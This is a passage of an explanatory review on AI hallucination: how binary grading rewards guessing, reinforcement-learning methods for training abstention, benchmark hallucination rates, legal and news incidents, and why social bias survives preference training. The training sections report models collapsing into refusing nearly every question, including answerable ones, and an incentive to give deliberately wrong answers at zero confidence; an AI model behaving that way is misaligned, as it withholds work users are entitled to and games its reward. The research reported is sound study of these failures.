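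Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, two passes of reinforcement learning raised the models' scores on unseen questions by about 9% on QuALITY and 3% on TriviaQA. Those scores alone would show an improvement, even though the same kind of training had made the models more likely to pick false facts from their own reasoning.

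## Why guessing is rewarded, and how models are trained to abstain

Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. "I don't know" then scores the same as a falsehood, and abstention is never the best response. The proof takes two lines:

- An abstention always scores 0.
- An answer with probability q of being correct scores q on average, and q is above 0 for at least one answer.

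The second line holds because one of the possible answers must be correct. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know." OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that web search doesn't change this, because a model whose search finds nothing still does better to guess.

The effect is visible on SimpleQA's short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than the earlier o4-mini because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

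The proof describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't establish how strongly development pushes models towards it. Development could do this in two obvious ways. Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by test scores, and the usual outcome rewards in reinforcement learning apply binary grading directly during training.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and HLE (an exam-style test). Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, but judging by its instructions, an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but nine that reward guessing can easily outweigh a separate test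 of hallucination.

### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose to add a confidence target, t, to the questions in existing benchmarks. The prompt tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected score of answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

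This is positive only if q is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, answering earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% the average is 0.2 points, so it should answer. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, and the version in *Nature* corrects it to 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile for any model more than 67% sure.

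Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Hallucination researchers have done the same, but mostly without telling the model about the penalty. The right amount of caution depends on the stakes, since making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than giving the wrong weight limit for an elevator. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the test partly measures whether the model's usual caution happens to suit it.

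Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the case for a safer model by giving four models a simple check against hallucination. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct: without → with check | Wrong: without → with check |
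|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a stated penalty of 1 point for an error, it raised every model's score. When the prompt said that errors had no penalty, the model instead used the check to pick the better of its two answers and never abstained. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

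Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as it rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

Real users also rarely state a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their scheme does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", though a hedge is often more useful than no answer.

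### Confidence after reinforcement learning

A model can follow a confidence target only if its confidence matches how often it is right. According to OpenAI's 2023 report, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

The formula for training under a KL penalty suggests why. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, the starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and each is right that often. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, A's average reward is 0.2 higher than B's. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. The model now chooses the better answer more often, as intended, but A is still right only 60% of the time, so the probabilities no longer reflect the answers' accuracy.

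GPT-4's figures are now old, and newer studies mostly measure decisions instead of probabilities. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained two open Qwen3 models with ordinary binary rewards. They then asked the models to meet accuracy targets from 0% to 90% and measured how far accuracy on the answered questions fell short. For the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, the average shortfall was zero on grade-school mathematics but 37 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The models barely changed their behaviour when the target changed. The study measured them only after training, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence reinforcement learning caused.

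### Do models carry a signal of their own ignorance?

Abstention training can work only if something inside a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Interpretability researchers, including a team at Anthropic in 2025, have studied circuits that recognise familiar names and linked some hallucinations to these circuits misfiring. For instance, a model might recognise a scientist's name and answer a question about her even though it has learned nothing relevant to that question.

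In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that either had an answer or had none, for example because a necessary document had been removed. Just before the model wrote its first word, they took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The sign of this margin predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

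The margin does help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. They also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so making them more cautious overall would not fix both errors.

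Nguyen and colleagues then attached adjustable gates to the models' components and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. A median of 5% of the components mattered. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

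The components don't divide into two groups as neatly as this account suggests. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that supposedly favour answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering more often than from answering to abstaining. The researchers infer that these components help to separate the two kinds of question as well as pushing towards an answer.

The signal is still usable. A small classifier that read only the circuit's components made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin, and cut unwarranted abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen components did barely better than the margin. However, an existing detector that reads the model's full internal state reached about 79%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding the circuit.

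Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that nobody could answer from the information given. They did not study answerable questions that a model gets wrong, such as when an obscure person's birthday is, and a signal that a question is unanswerable might not help with those.

### Paying a model to abstain

The simplest training method gives a small reward for abstaining. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this with search agents, which are models that look up several documents before they answer. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned a fixed amount in between. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the questions required facts from more than one Wikipedia page.

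When the model had no earlier training in search, a refusal reward of 0.05 made it refuse 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. In theory, that reward should favour refusal only when the chance of a correct answer is below 5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of searching, since refusing takes one step and a correct answer takes many.

The training algorithm, GRPO, probably made this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. A refusal worth 0.05 among seven wrong answers gets the same advantage as a correct answer worth 1 among seven wrong answers.

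The collapse did not happen when the model was first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. It then gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Zhang and colleagues improved this trade-off by making the reward for refusing depend on the question. They estimated p, how often an ordinarily trained model answers the question correctly, and set the basic reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ. The constant γ, which they call "courage", worked best at 0.2. Refusing then earns about 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time, and about 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering and refusing earn about the same reward on average when the model is right about 25% of the time. They also lowered the reward whenever the model refused more often than expected.

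| Refusal reward, after imitation | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.20 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.80 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Adapted to the question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adaptive reward produced about as many errors as a fixed reward of 0.20 but kept four more correct answers in every hundred. Compared with no refusal reward, it removed more than a third of the errors and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. This is a good trade-off, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one fairly small model. The method also needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p.

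Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model without search training refused 52.2% of test questions, while the model that had first imitated searches refused only 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models often have less information about minority cultures and under-represented groups. A reward tied to past success could train a model to refuse questions about them more often, which would reduce false answers but serve these groups less well than others.

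### How penalties can silence a model

Many researchers have used Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule directly as a training reward, with +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that this reward can lead a model to refuse every question, including those it can answer.

Let v be the number that controls whether the model answers, so that it answers with probability a = σ(v). If it would be right with probability q, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The combined push of the reward and the KL penalty on v is

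a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the value in the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Once the model almost always abstains, both the reward for answering and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model nearly vanish. A penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point therefore fails just when it should prevent the collapse.

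If each question had its own v, training would not push the model to abstain on questions with a positive m. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions. Suppose λ is 4.5 and the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. The expected reward for answering is then about 0.7 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The quickest way to raise the average reward is to answer all questions less often, and the model can almost stop answering before it learns to tell easy questions from hard ones. The average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress.

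Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In control runs where the hard questions contributed no reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. That model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of them, so the collapse need not be permanent.

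The researchers built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points on average, which is necessary for the collapse. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Training that doesn't meet these conditions may avoid the collapse. TruthRL, an earlier method with a penalty of 1, reduced hallucination without runaway refusal, perhaps because answering everything would not have lost points on average on its training data.

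GRPO causes a further problem with larger penalties. Suppose a model almost always abstains, so that a group of attempts contains at most one answer. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer's advantage has the same size whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Training then pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4.5, it should answer only above 82%, so GRPO encourages the guesses between 50% and 82% that the penalty was meant to discourage.

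### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend that a model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c, in each answer. After training, a separate rule can withhold low-confidence answers. Damani and colleagues had proposed a reward for this kind of training in 2025, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). It rewards correct answers and subtracts a Brier score penalty, (y − c)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

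The Brier score gives a model the lowest average penalty when it reports its true chance of being right. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0. But the score can't be the only reward. A model that is right 30% of the time also has an average penalty of 0.21 for an honest report, and it could reduce this to zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues prove that the reward for correctness always removes this incentive if it has more weight than the Brier score.

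In their experiments, a version of this training raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They used a simple classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state, but did not test whether the training works equally well when the model writes its confidence in words.

He and colleagues tested written confidence using RLCR on Qwen3 models. The 30-billion-parameter model lost no overall accuracy and became better at withholding doubtful answers in mathematics and science. It reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, which limits how finely the threshold for withholding an answer can be set.

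### Training on a stated target

RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, puts the target in the prompt and lets the model decide whether to answer. An earlier attempt to train this behavior had failed, and hallucination rates stayed the same whatever the target. Some researchers suspected that a single model couldn't work at every level of caution.

He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Most groups of attempts contained only one or two different rewards. If all the rewards in a group are the same, there is nothing to learn, and if there are two different rewards, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. Targets of 90% and 10% then give almost the same training signal. RLEC subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

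This exposes the model to very large penalties, such as 9 points at a target of 90%, which can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. This doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile, because every reward for a given target is multiplied by the same positive number. When b was fixed at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply, and when b was fixed at 1, the model never learned to distinguish the targets.

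In the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy fell short of 90% when the target was set that high.

The next table compares the three kinds of training in the larger model. For each target t, a correct answer scores 1 − t points, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The table shows the average score over targets from 0 to 90%.

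| Qwen3-30B | Binary rewards | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it must answer | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Score, all questions | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| Score, competition mathematics | −0.169 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| Score, SimpleQA-Verified | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

Both methods helped greatly with competition mathematics, where a model can often detect whether a solution has worked. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA-Verified, RLCR helped the smaller model but not the larger one. RLEC more than halved the loss but still scored below zero, the score a model would earn by never answering. The answers it did give fell about as far short of the target as before, by 37 percentage points on average. He and colleagues suggest that such errors come from missing knowledge, which leaves confidence control little information to use. The pretraining argument also predicts the most hallucination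 on this kind of fact.

### Have developers adopted these methods?

Developers are interested in training models to abstain. RLEC comes partly from ByteDance and the adaptive refusal reward partly from Alibaba, but both papers report experiments on open Qwen models with at most 30 billion parameters, not on a commercial chatbot. In the guidance for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but does not say how much worse a wrong answer is.

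The best public sign of a change in practice is that GPT-5-mini abstains more often, although OpenAI has not tied this to any of the methods above. Grading has also begun to change. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. A model trained for a higher target will still lose points, because it will abstain on questions where guessing would raise its expected score.

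## How often deployed models still state falsehoods

The meaning of a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. Suppose a cautious model answers 45% of questions correctly, gets 5% wrong and abstains on the other 50%. Its hallucination rate is 5% of all questions, 9% of those it didn't get right (5 out of 55), or 10% of those it tried to answer (5 out of 50). A less cautious model might answer 80% correctly, get 15% wrong and abstain on 5%.

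| Wrong answers as a share of | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5% | 15% |
| Questions without a correct answer | 9% | 75% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 10% | 16% |

The bolder model looks eight times as bad on the second measure, but any given answer from it is only about 1.6 times as likely to be wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the third measure, because the second covers only what a model does when it doesn't have the answer.

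The error rate for long answers also depends on whether a checker counts false claims or answers that contain at least one. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of answers will contain a falsehood.

### Factual questions without web search

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the second measure in its benchmark of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had published, and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer without tools such as web search, and another model marks each response as correct,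 incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that aren't correct.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy. Figures marked "about" are estimates of missing values, based on the published ones and assuming that partial answers neither add nor subtract points.

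| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions without a correct answer | 11% | about 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers marked right or wrong | about 7% | about 24% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also made over four times as many false statements. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a false answer, while Carbon usually abstained or gave a partial answer. A developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference and choose Fable 5.1.

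Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, at 4%. But it was not among the top three on net score, so with so few errors it must have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis at one point listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

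Models have improved a lot on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1 because it lacks the easiest questions, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the best models' progress. The ranking also dates quickly, and by 20 November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) had announced results for the newer Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

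The company now also includes the hallucination rate in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where it counts for 5% of the total and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. Binary grading rewards guessing whenever there is any chance of being right, but for a model that gets half the questions right and 5% wrong, one more guess raises its expected index score only if the guess has a better than 53% chance of being right.

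News reports often misstate what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the second figure as a share of all answers, which is impossible because the two would add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so the model gave false answers to about 40% of all questions, which fits its net score of 13.

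Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, put Carbon's rate at 4.2% on 7 November, although Artificial Analysis had listed it at 11% a week earlier. Voss may have confused Carbon with Argon, whose rate of 4% could well be 4.2% before rounding. Voss also writes that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. Artificial Analysis did list a rate of 22% for a version of that model, but again only as a share of the questions it didn't get right.

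### Citations in longer conversations

Short questions with one right answer are easy to grade, but people also ask chatbots for explanations, advice and sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

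Another language model generated two follow-up questions from the user, so each conversation had three turns. The prompts required the tested models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources, and read them in full where it could, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't support the claim.

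For programming questions, the judge instead looked for packages or functions that don't exist, and marked the whole response as a hallucination if it found one. The rates for the first three fields are therefore shares of claims, while the rate for programming is a share of responses, and the overall average mixes the two. To save money, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, with up to five claims per response, so the rates come from 500 conversations rather than 950.

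| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate of 60.0% includes correct facts attributed to the wrong paper, so it doesn't mean that 60% of what the model wrote was untrue. The rates for research and medicine are so high partly because, without web search, the model has to recall references from memory, which it can hardly do.

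Web search mostly solves the problem of sources that don't exist. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. It helped less with making sure that sources supported the claims. The share of claims that their sources didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues give an example of a false claim that correctly cites a real paper on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions. The claim is that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but they were chosen to have answers that should *not* change over time. A reader who only checks that the paper exists will miss this mistake.

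The difference between the two models may come more from which sources they used than from how carefully they used them. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read and probably easier to summarise correctly.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had checked by hand, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. I wouldn't read much into a gap of two or three points between models, but the effect of web search in research and medicine is far too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

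Early errors can persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, and the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations. The rate fell in programming, apparently because users start with a broad request and then ask about one function or one bug.

Newer and larger models did better. Without reasoning or web search, GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, averaged 85.1%, GPT-5 71.8%, and GPT-5.2 58.8%. Anthropic has since gone from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has released several models, so the table describes the best models of early 2026, not today's.

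In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about things they had invented and others about obscure real ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models often declined the questions about invented works and papers but tended to guess about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one leaves just enough to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the theory of pretraining errors, which predicts that models will struggle most with facts that few pages mention.

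### Errors when the prompt contains the facts

Models make fewer errors when they only have to summarise a text they are given. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a public ranking for this task. It replaced its original test because the models' scores had clustered near the top. Voss reports that GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% on the ranking as of July 2026. Voss's mistake about Carbon is a reason to treat this figure as approximate.

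Models still hallucinate on harder closed-domain tasks. *HalluWorld* includes questions about small grid worlds whose true state is known exactly. On the hardest of these questions, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning 17.8%. OpenAI's much older o3 did slightly better, at 15.5%.

These figures overstate the general error rate, because the hard set consists of 12 combinations of task and text format on which at least five models had done poorly. GPT-5.5's results in that set ranged from 0% on two combinations to 37.5% on another. Still, a newer model is evidently not more reliable at everything, and a model can make false statements even on tasks that require no outside knowledge.

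### Developers' own figures

Developers also publish hallucination rates, some of them very low, usually from tests they chose and ran themselves. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the GPT-5 family without web search had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. But GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard.

Both figures could be right. LongFact's questions are about topics that the web covers extensively, and answers don't need a supporting reference for each claim. HalluHard includes many obscure topics and counts a wrong reference as an error. A GPT-5 user should expect something closer to the first figure when asking for an overview of a famous subject, and closer to the second when asking for a referenced summary of a little-cited paper.

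Web search makes some older tests too easy to be informative. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so even a much more reliable model could gain only a couple of points.

OpenAI has also claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts. The company's figure is relative, so it could mean a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, which would still be alarming in a medical answer, or from 2% to just under 1%. A model can also make fewer false claims simply by writing shorter answers, so the total number of claims matters too, as it did for o3 on PersonQA.

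Google has published a benchmark that measures models' factual accuracy on text and images and how often they hedge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, reports that accuracy on tasks with images was below 50%, that search tools helped, and that Google's own model ranked first. A company that designs a test knows better than its competitors what the test rewards, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The benchmark also checks models' knowledge against Wikipedia, so it can count a model as wrong for correcting a mistake there.

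Independent tests also have weaknesses, as the judge in HalluHard shows. Their main advantage is that the same people test every developer's models in the same way. A developer's internal comparison of two versions of a model can be useful evidence of improvement, but customers can't use it to choose between companies' models.

### Court filings and news

Lawyers have repeatedly filed court documents with invented citations. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight fabricated quotations.

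The count could have risen eightfold without models becoming less reliable, if eight times as many lawyers used chatbots and checked their work as badly as before. The count also depends on how many judges and opposing lawyers look for fabricated citations, and they have probably become more alert. To calculate an error rate, one would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, including those in which someone caught the mistake in time.

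The tracker probably also misses a more common error, in which the case is real but doesn't support the argument. On HalluHard's legal questions, a third of Opus 4.5's claims cited a source that didn't exist or didn't support them, even with web search. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

Voss reports that in October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a review priced at about AU$440,000, after readers found fabricated academic citations and an invented quote in it. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court treated them as Google's own statements rather than as search results. If other courts agree, hallucinations will bring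 developers legal costs as well as technical problems.

In tests by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated, according to the data graphics website Voronoi. The tests covered several languages and regions.

However, an assistant can misrepresent the news without hallucinating, for example by leaving out essential context or crediting the wrong outlet. News is also harder than most subjects for a language model because the events happened after its training, so the answer depends on what a search finds and how well the model uses it. The tests date from 2025 and the assistants have changed since, so 45% is not a current estimate. The tests still show that the problem extends beyond obscure facts and unusual tests to an ordinary use of these products.

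### Have models stopped hallucinating?

AI models still hallucinate, so Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that they no longer do is false if taken literally. On the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon gave roughly 140 false answers and Claude Fable 5.1 gave roughly 660. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, must have given at least 50.

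Huang might have meant only that hallucination has become rare when a good model can look things up. Search does bring accuracy on simple factual questions close to the limit of what the test can measure, and it removes most nonexistent sources from research answers. But when Fan and colleagues gave two of the best models of early 2026 a search engine, between 30% and 38% of their output on average still failed, mostly because the model cited a real source that didn't support its claim. Today's models may do considerably better on the same questions, but only a very large improvement would make such errors rare.

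How often a model states falsehoods also depends on what people ask. A student who asks for the capital of Australia will almost never get a false answer from a current model. A lawyer who asks for precedents on a narrow point is much more likely to get one, and her answer also takes longer to check.

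## Why inherited social bias survives preference training

Social bias is hard to train away because nobody can check a single rating of a job application for bias the way a reader can look up a doubtful citation. Pretraining also does little to discourage this bias.

### How associations in text become associations in a model

A language model learns what words mean largely from the words around them. "Cause" is neutral in itself, but people mostly write about causing damage or illness and about restoring peace or health. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes experiments in which people rated such words as neutral but linked them with good or bad things on indirect tests.

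Stereotypes can form the same way. If news reports often mention an ethnic group alongside crime, a model will connect the two even if no report says members of the group are criminals. Apsel and Jones cite several studies in which simple statistical models of word meaning, trained on ordinary text, reproduced the associations people show on psychological tests of bias.

Developers can't remove all such patterns. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that language models depend on imbalances in which words occur together. Without them, a model couldn't associate "surgeon" more strongly with hospitals than with orchestras.

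The pretraining loss also penalizes a false date but not a stereotype that matches the training text. Suppose that in the training text, "she" follows "The nurse said that" 85% of the time and "he" follows it 15% of the time. A model that predicts these shares has an average loss of 0.42 on that word. A model that gives each pronoun 50% has a loss of 0.69, so pretraining pushes it towards the stereotype. A model that expects the wrong date for someone's birthday has a higher loss whenever the true date appears. More text about the person will correct the date, but more text of the same kind about nurses only makes the estimate of 85% more precise.

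OpenAI's proof about pretraining errors sorts statements into valid ones and errors, but social bias can appear in statements that are all valid. "The nurse said that she was tired" and the same sentence with "he" are both valid, and the bias is in how often the model produces each one.

### What a rater can't see

Ratings of single answers miss bias for a similar reason. Suppose a company uses a model to screen CVs of equal quality. The model recommends an interview for 62% of the CVs with names from one group and 55% of the CVs with names from another. For every 1,000 applicants from each group, it recommends 70 more people from the first group.

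A labeler helping to train this model sees one CV and two possible answers, perhaps a recommendation to interview and a polite rejection, each with sensible reasons. She can judge which is better for this applicant, but she can't see what the model would have written if the applicant had a different name. Even if she tallied 20 decisions for each group, the disadvantaged group would get more interview recommendations than the other about a quarter of the time by chance.

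To detect the gap reliably from separate sets of CVs, an auditor would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.62 · 0.38 + 0.55 · 0.45) / 0.07² ≈ 770

In the formula for the number of CVs needed per group, the 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

Submitting each CV twice and changing only the name is much more efficient. Suppose the name changes the decision for 9% of CVs, with 8% favouring the first group and 1% the second. The gap is still 7 points, but about 140 CVs are enough to detect it. An auditor can easily run this test, but ordinary preference data seldom contains such pairs.

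The reward model has the same limitation as the labeler, because it scores one answer to one prompt at a time. The gap between 62% and 55% is an average over many prompts, and the usual training objective has no term for it. If the interview and the rejection get equal rewards, preference training doesn't change the odds between them.

Raters may also add their own bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) points out that the people whose preferences guide alignment have implicit biases too. Suppose raters choose the rejection 52% of the time when a CV has a name from the second group, and 50% of the time when it has a name from the first. If the model starts with a 55% chance of recommending each CV from the second group, perfect training at β = 0.1 would lower that chance to about 35%. A preference this slight would be almost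 impossible to notice in any one rater's work, though real training moves models much less than the formula predicts.

### Testing for bias without asking about it

Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compares how models judge speakers of African American English and Standard American English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English, so one version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, since what people write about differs between dialects in real life.

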